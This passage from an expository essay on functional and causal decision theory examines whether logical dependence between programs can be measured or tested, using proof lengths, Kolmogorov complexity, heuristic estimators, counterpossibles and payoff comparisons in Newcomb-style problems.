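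This kind of disagreement cannot occur with Kolmogorov complexity, because K(s, t) always equals, up to a constant, K(s) plus the complexity of t given the shortest program for s. Janzing and Schölkopf use this equation to show that their Markov condition has the same consequences for a graph as the statistical one. Proof lengths need not satisfy such an equation, so the savings may not fit any causal graph.

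A commenter on the post objects that the looser version covers only positive dependence. In probability theory, F and G are negatively dependent when the probability of both is lower than the product of their probabilities. But having a proof of F can't make G harder to prove. The saving also can't fall below zero, apart from a few extra symbols, because two separate proofs together already prove both facts.

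The objection matters for decisions because an agent can learn that two opponents are related to her without learning which one she should cooperate with. The proof that A outputs 1 shares about as much with the proof that its reversed version outputs 0 as with the proof that B outputs 1. Mutual information is never negative either, but an agent who calculates it from her credences can check in those credences whether two outputs tend to match or to differ. A saving of 990 lines isn't calculated from a distribution, so she has none to check. She could work out which opponent to cooperate with by reading the joint proofs, but she would then need a rule for changing A's output in a proof, which the measure doesn't supply.

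### Charging for time

Krajíček uses a measure that does count the cost of a search. The computer scientist Leonid Levin defined the time-bounded complexity of a string w, given a string u, as

Kt(w | u) = the minimum of (program length + log t),

where the minimum is over all programs that produce w from u, t is the number of steps the program takes, and the logarithm is to base 2. A search that takes a trillion steps adds about 40 bits.

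Krajíček assigns each provable formula the lowest Kt of any of its proofs, given the formula. If this value is i, every proof search algorithm for the system needs at least on the order of 2ⁱ steps, and some algorithm finds a proof in 2ᶜⁱ steps for some constant c. In many systems, some formulas have short proofs but a high i, so those proofs are hard to find.

An agent could use Kt to measure how much easier a proof about A makes it to find a proof about B. Suppose A takes a trillion steps on x, and a record of those steps counts as a proof of its output. That time adds 40 bits to Kt. Given the record, she can prove B's output in about 1,000 steps, which add only 10 bits, so she saves about 30. The record saves her nothing for C. But the program length in Kt depends on the programming language, and changing the language could easily shift it by more than 30 bits.

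### Direction

None of these comparisons yet shows whether an arrow runs from A to P or from P to A. Algorithmic mutual information is symmetric, so the algorithmic Markov condition identifies only a set of Markov equivalent graphs, as *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) points out. The saving in proof length is also symmetric.

A collider could still reveal the direction. Suppose the predictor P copies A's output unless a bug makes it output 0. Suppose also that A outputs 1, P has the bug, and proving the bug from P's code takes 500 lines. The proof about A and the proof about the bug share no steps. But if the agent may assume that P outputs 0 and has already proved that A outputs 1, she can prove the bug in a few more lines, which saves her nearly 500. The two facts are independent on their own but dependent given P's output, so both arrows point to P.

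On x, however, P works correctly and outputs 1. If the agent assumes this, she can prove in a few lines that P has no bug and that A outputs 1, so there is almost no description left to shorten. Her earlier credences revealed the collider because they also allowed for P failing. Proofs only establish what is true, so she can see this pattern only if P has made a mistake.

Another rule Janzing and Schölkopf use to choose between directions is that the distribution of a cause should share no information with the mechanism that turns it into its effect. In *Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models*, Janzing, Sun and Schölkopf (2009) consider a variable Y with a bell-shaped distribution and a variable X that is 1 whenever Y exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, X is 1 in 16% of cases. If X were the cause, its mechanism would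 have to produce two separate pieces of a bell curve, and X would have to be 1 in exactly 16% of cases for the pieces to fit together. That would be an unlikely coincidence, so Y is more likely to be the cause. But the rule requires distributions, and A's output on x has only one value. The agent could get a distribution by varying the input, but she would again have to choose which inputs to include.

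Janzing and Schölkopf suggest that limits on computing time might also help to identify causes, because algorithmic mutual information loses its symmetry when programs must finish within a fixed time. For instance, multiplying two large primes is easy, but as far as anyone knows, recovering them from the product is very hard. If P published a summary of A's calculation that was equally hard to reverse, one could quickly get from the calculation to the summary but not back, which would suggest that A comes first. This would not help with an exact copy, because A's calculation and B's are equally easy to derive from each other. Janzing and Schölkopf leave a theory of causal inference based on such limits for future work.

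### Arguments that fall short of proof

People are often confident of mathematical statements that nobody has proved. *Operationalizing FDT* therefore suggests comparing heuristic arguments instead of proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes a heuristic estimator, a program that would take a statement and a set of such arguments and return its best guess at the probability that the statement is true. A program that checks proofs gives no answer until it finds a valid one, but an estimator always gives an answer. It treats two parts of a problem as independent unless an argument points out a relationship between them.

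Suppose an estimator assigns probability 0.5 each to "A outputs 1" and "B outputs 1", and, without further arguments, 0.25 to both being true. If the agent adds the argument that B runs A's code, the estimate for both should rise to 0.5. If she instead adds the argument that B runs A's code and reverses the output, it should fall to 0. An estimator can therefore express negative dependence, which proof lengths can't. The agent can also leave out the record of A's run while keeping the argument about B's code, which is easier than erasing a memory. But she still has to decide which arguments to leave out, as she did when she tried to forget A's output.

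These estimates are again credences, whereas the post proposes measuring how much the arguments themselves overlap. To do that, the agent needs to know which arguments to compare. The shortest argument for a statement could be an empty one, since an estimator gives an answer even without an argument. She could look for the shortest argument that makes the statement at least 70% likely, or 99% likely, but the graph may depend on which threshold she picks. With her earlier credences, "the sum in x is large" makes an output of 1 at least 70% likely for A, B, P and E. At that threshold all four share one short argument, and they share nothing once she takes the sum as given. At 99%, A, B and P require the rest of A's calculation and E does not, so B and P remain linked to A.

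There is also no settled account of which heuristic arguments are good. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* acknowledges that, without a formal definition, one can't assess how often a spurious argument would support a false conclusion. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to easily predict its own errors. This would rule out a mistake like the agent's credence of 0.6 that C matches A, if the estimator could easily predict that the figure was too high.

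## Whether there is a right answer and how it could be checked

The methods described so far can produce different graphs for the same five programs. The graph may depend on the agent's credences, the inputs she samples or the proof system she uses. To choose between graphs, she needs a way to find out that one is wrong.

### Predicting a new experiment

A causal graph predicts the results of experiments that nobody has run. If one analyst thinks that football matches cause traffic jams and another thinks that jams cause matches, the police can settle the matter by creating jams on randomly chosen days, because only the second analyst expects this to make matches more common.

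Suppose two reasoners have the source code of all five programs and have run them on x and on thousands of other inputs. One draws arrows from A to B and P. The other draws the same arrows and adds one from A to E. They agree about all the code and outputs, and disagree only about what E would output on x if A output 0 there. They can't settle this by running the programs.

Two reasoners can make the same choice and still disagree about what would have happened had they chosen differently. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay when she gets the letter. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay, and both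 infer from the letter that they have termites. The causal decision theorist thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000. The functional decision theorist thinks the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter.

We can get evidence for a causal claim about a single event from similar cases. If Suzy breaks a window with a rock, nobody can observe that window at that moment without the throw, but we can observe similar windows that nobody throws rocks at. *Counter Countermathematical Explanations* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) contrasts physical facts, which often have nearly perfect duplicates that we can experiment on, with mathematical facts, which we can't vary this way. The closest thing to a duplicate of A's output on x is A's output on a similar input, and the agent would need to know which similarities matter.

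### A missing method or a missing fact

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason about unproved conjectures. They also argue that an agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her algorithm had a different output, and doesn't need to handle every impossible supposition. People often notice when someone is predicting them and think about how their choices affect the prediction, so workable heuristics must exist.

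Some critics doubt that anyone can control a mathematical function. Defenders of functional decision theory reply that a deterministic agent who follows causal decision theory can take only one act, yet she compares it with acts she will not take. If this is legitimate, they argue, a functional decision theorist may likewise compare outputs that her function will not give.

A different physical act could follow from a different past without contradiction, but no logically consistent world contains a different output of the same function on the same input. The human heuristics may also avoid this problem instead of solving it. Someone who wonders what a friend would have predicted if she had chosen differently may be imagining herself with a different character, which is logically possible.

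Demski and Garrabrant are less sure that correct answers exist. They suggest we may be fooling ourselves, because we write decision problems from the outside and can easily swap one agent for another. But they don't think calling the answers subjective helps much, since intelligent agents do somehow compare their options, and we don't know how.

A person who knows she will take $10 instead of $5 might be asked what would happen if she took the $5. She might answer that she would have to be blind. The answer is absurd but harmless, because she still sees that the $5 is worse. The formal agent in the five-and-ten problem makes an absurd prediction about the better option, and so it takes the worse one. This suggests a weaker standard, on which an agent's answers may be wrong in detail as long as they rank its options correctly. The standard is easy to apply to a choice between $5 and $10, but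 in Newcomb's problem decision theorists disagree about which ranking is correct.

### Doing without impossible suppositions

One response is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. On this view, there are only the acts an agent takes and the observations she gets. Before she decides, she doesn't know what she will do, so she can work out what follows from each option and choose the one with the best guaranteed result. Once she knows her act, every "if" statement about the other options is true merely because its "if" part is false, so she can discard them all.

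This approach makes it hard for one person to assess another's choice. Suppose an agent defects against her twin, and a researcher has already run her program. For him, "if she had cooperated, she would have got 2" and "if she had cooperated, she would have got 0" are both true, so he has no grounds for calling her choice a mistake. The agent herself can still find a spurious proof if she works out her action too early.

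Another response is to suppose that the code was different. Say a robot reads its own code, which makes it turn left, and it turns left. On this view, if it had turned right, it would have had different code and read that instead. The robot imagines that its programmers wrote something else, so it doesn't need to imagine a program giving an output it can't give. This means that something earlier in history was different too.

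If the agent applies this to A, then E and C still output 1, and B and P output 0 provided that their builders copied or read whatever code she had. The result is less clear for a twin whose builders wrote the same algorithm independently, because a change in her programmers' history need not affect those builders.

The imagined history may also be a poor guide to action. Suppose the robot has learned from long experience that turning left pays $10 and turning right pays $5. A world in which its code makes it turn right anyway may be very unusual. If turning right pays $200 in a tenth of such worlds and $5 in the rest, it looks worth $24.50 on average, so the robot will turn right and get $5. Like someone who gives up smoking in the lesion problem, the robot picks an act because agents who take it tend to be lucky. A defender can reply that it is even stranger to imagine a program built to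 maximize money knowingly choosing less. But a world can be possible without being relevant to the robot's decision.

### Conditionals as the agent's own opinions

A subjectivist keeps statements about what would happen but treats them as opinions that needn't follow from proofs. Suppose an agent has proved that she will not take the $10. In classical logic it follows that if she takes it she gets nothing, but she may still hold that she would get $10 if she took it. Her conditional probability of getting $10 if she takes it can also be a basic opinion, so she doesn't have to calculate it by dividing by the zero probability that she takes it. This also lets an agent cross the bridge in Troll Bridge, because she can reject the inference that would otherwise stop her.

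One rule remains, which is that her opinion about the act she actually takes must agree with what she expects to happen. The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how much this rule can settle. The agent and her twin have the same beliefs:

| What she believes her twin will do | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Her choice | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, whatever she does | 2 | 3 | defect | 1 |
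| defect, whatever she does | 0 | 1 | defect | 1 |
| the same as she does | 2 | 1 | cooperate | 2 |

Experience contradicts the first belief, because she expects 3 and gets 1, but it never contradicts the second or third. An agent with the second belief will defect in every game, get the 1 she expects, and never learn that she could have had 2.

Kasirzadeh objects to a related proposal, in which each person decides which mathematical falsehoods count as possible. She argues that explanations need true conditionals, and that such judgements can only make a conditional acceptable to someone, not true. A decision-maker might reply that she only needs opinions she can act on. But if we accept that reply, we can no longer say that an agent with the second belief is wrong about what depends on her decision, and a discovery method has no fact to find.

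### Conditional independence as a standard

*Operationalizing FDT* allows a graph to be wrong without appealing to impossible worlds. It calls the rules of conditional independence "the only actual content of causality that I care about", so a graph is wrong if it implies an independence that doesn't hold in the agent's credences.

As the earlier examples showed, this standard can't correct an agent who has misunderstood the programs, and it may not settle whether an arrow runs from A to P or from P to A.

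The post also relies partly on intuition to judge impossible suppositions. In one example, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy can press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press it and loses $1 if exactly one does. The copies must all act alike, so the penalty can never apply. But a causal decision theorist who expects the other two copies not to press will still not press, to avoid the penalty, and will get nothing. The post calls this unreasonable, but grants that functional decision theory also considers impossible cases and that preferring its impossible cases to those of causal decision theory is subjective.

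### Why causal decision theorists do not want the graph

Causal decision theorists can accept that B's output matches A's for a logical reason and still deny that this should affect the agent's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, not evidence of one. Cooperating with a twin is evidence that the twin will cooperate, but it doesn't cause the twin to do so. Even if Newcomb's predictor never errs, someone who takes one box would have been $1,000 richer taking both. A causal decision theorist also doesn't need a graph of logical dependence to prepare for the problem, since she would already choose to become a one-boxer before the predictor examines her.

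Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a version of the story in which Death finds people using an appointment book. Death has perfectly predicted which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow, and the agent values her life at $1,000,000. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict, and if she lets it choose the city, she has a 50% chance of survival. A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as fixed, so going to the city where Death seems less likely to be appears to give her at least a 50% chance without paying for the coin. She therefore refuses it, even though she believes that Death will find her wherever she decides to go.

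This is a serious objection because the agent's reasons for refusing the coin conflict with her own beliefs. But it doesn't show that there is a correct graph of logical dependence, since an evidential decision theorist, who doesn't use such a graph, would also buy the coin.

### Counterpossibles in mathematics

Philosophers also argue about counterpossibles for reasons unrelated to decisions. Vacuists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that all counterpossibles are true by default. On this view, the agent can't use them to work out what depends on A.

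Non-vacuists think that some counterpossibles are false. A favourite example is about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to do something mathematically impossible, squaring the circle. It seems true that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have. Kasirzadeh accepts this judgement, which supports leaving C's output unchanged when we imagine a different output for A. But the two halves of the Hobbes example, as she notes, share no mathematical structure, whereas A shares a great deal with B, P and E.

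Her own target is a theory of explanation by the philosopher Sam Baron and colleagues. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years. Because 13 is prime, they rarely coincide with predators that have shorter cycles. On their account, the primeness of 13 explains the cicadas' cycle because the cicadas would not have had that cycle if 13 had not been prime. To evaluate this conditional, one changes 13 and keeps as much of the rest of mathematics as possible, for example by replacing multiplication with an operation that gives 13 for 2 × 6 and otherwise works as before.

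Kasirzadeh shows that the change spreads quickly:

1. In the new arithmetic, 2 × 6 = 13.
2. Since 6 = 2 × 3, it follows that 2 × 2 × 3 = 13.
3. But 2 × 2 = 4 and 4 × 3 = 12, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.
4. Therefore 12 = 13.

To avoid the contradiction, Baron could give up 2 × 3 = 6, 2 × 2 = 4, the number 12, or the argument's assumption that we may group the factors as we like. An agent who supposes that A outputs 0 has the same kind of choice.

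Kasirzadeh's second objection is that sometimes there are no steps to trace from the supposition to the result. If we suppose that none of 503, 504 and 505 is even, it follows immediately that their product is not even, and so not divisible by 6. She thinks this inference is too immediate to reveal how one fact depends on the other. A similar difficulty arises when B is an exact copy of A. If the agent sets the function they share, that already sets B's output, so the calculation can't provide independent evidence that B depends on A.

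Kasirzadeh's third objection is that the verdict depends on which impossible world we choose. Instead of supposing that 13 has extra factors, we could suppose that its only factor is 1. Then 13 would still not be prime, but a 13-year cycle would avoid predators even better, so the cicadas would keep it. Kasirzadeh suspects that philosophers choose the world that gives the verdict they already expect. The same suspicion applies to a functional decision theorist who picks the world in which B changes and E does not.

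Kasirzadeh's argument concerns explanation, not choice, and she doesn't claim that all counterpossibles are meaningless. She suggests that mathematics explains the length of the cicadas' cycle by showing that, given the ecological limits, an optimal cycle had to have that kind of length. We can explain B's agreement with A in the same way, since two correct runs of the same code on the same input must give the same output. This explanation doesn't require supposing anything impossible, but it also doesn't specify what the agent should hold fixed when she compares her options.

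### Judging a graph by its payoffs

If nobody can test a graph directly, perhaps we can test how well agents do when they use it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent's hypothetical scenarios as tools, like notes on scratch paper. Their main argument for functional decision theory is that agents who follow it get more of what they want.

Payoffs can show that some graphs are wrong. An agent who draws an arrow from A to the eye-colour predictor will take one empty box and lose $1,000. But payoffs can't distinguish between two graphs that recommend the same act, because agents who use them always earn the same amount. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who thinks the forecast matches her output with probability m values one-boxing at m × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at (1 − m) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. She one-boxes whenever m is above 0.5005, so an agent who puts m at 0.6 earns as much as one who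 correctly puts it at 0.99. In the termite case, the two theorists give opposite accounts of what would have happened, but both keep their $1,000.

Payoffs also measure a whole policy, which can be good on average and bad in a particular case. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose program will publish an agent's secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and she wrongly predicts this of an agent who would refuse with probability 0.0009. Agents who would pay always receive the threat and lose $1,000. Agents who would refuse lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. Refusing is therefore the better policy by $100, but an agent who has already received the threat loses $999,000 more by refusing than by paying. A functional decision theorist compares the average losses of the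 two policies, while a causal decision theorist compares the losses from refusing and paying once the threat has arrived.

The same disagreement affects any tournament between graphs. Suppose one contestant's graph has no arrows from her output, so she defects and takes both boxes. Another contestant's graph has arrows to her twin and her predictor, so she cooperates and takes one box. Their scores depend on what the organizer changes between contestants:

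| Contestant's graph | Opponent is a copy of the contestant | Opponent is always the original B | Predictor reads the contestant's program | Opaque box is always full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no arrows | 1 | 3 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| arrows to twin and predictor | 2 | 2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The second contestant wins if the opponent and the forecast change with the contestant, and the first wins if they stay the same. Causal decision theorists can accept the scores obtained when the predictor reads each program, as they accept the results of installing programs at random. But they reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.

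Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the problem is fair because the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how she decides. This excludes cases such as a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows evidential decision theory. But they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose a game punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of a particular functional decision theorist. That theorist always loses, while agents who follow other theories may win. The punishment depends only on the act, yet the game seems unfair to her. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with that of a causal decision theorist who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they know of no general rule for converting one game into the other. Such a rule would have to specify which parts of the game change when the agent changes, and the organizer would need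 to know that before using the scores to judge a graph.
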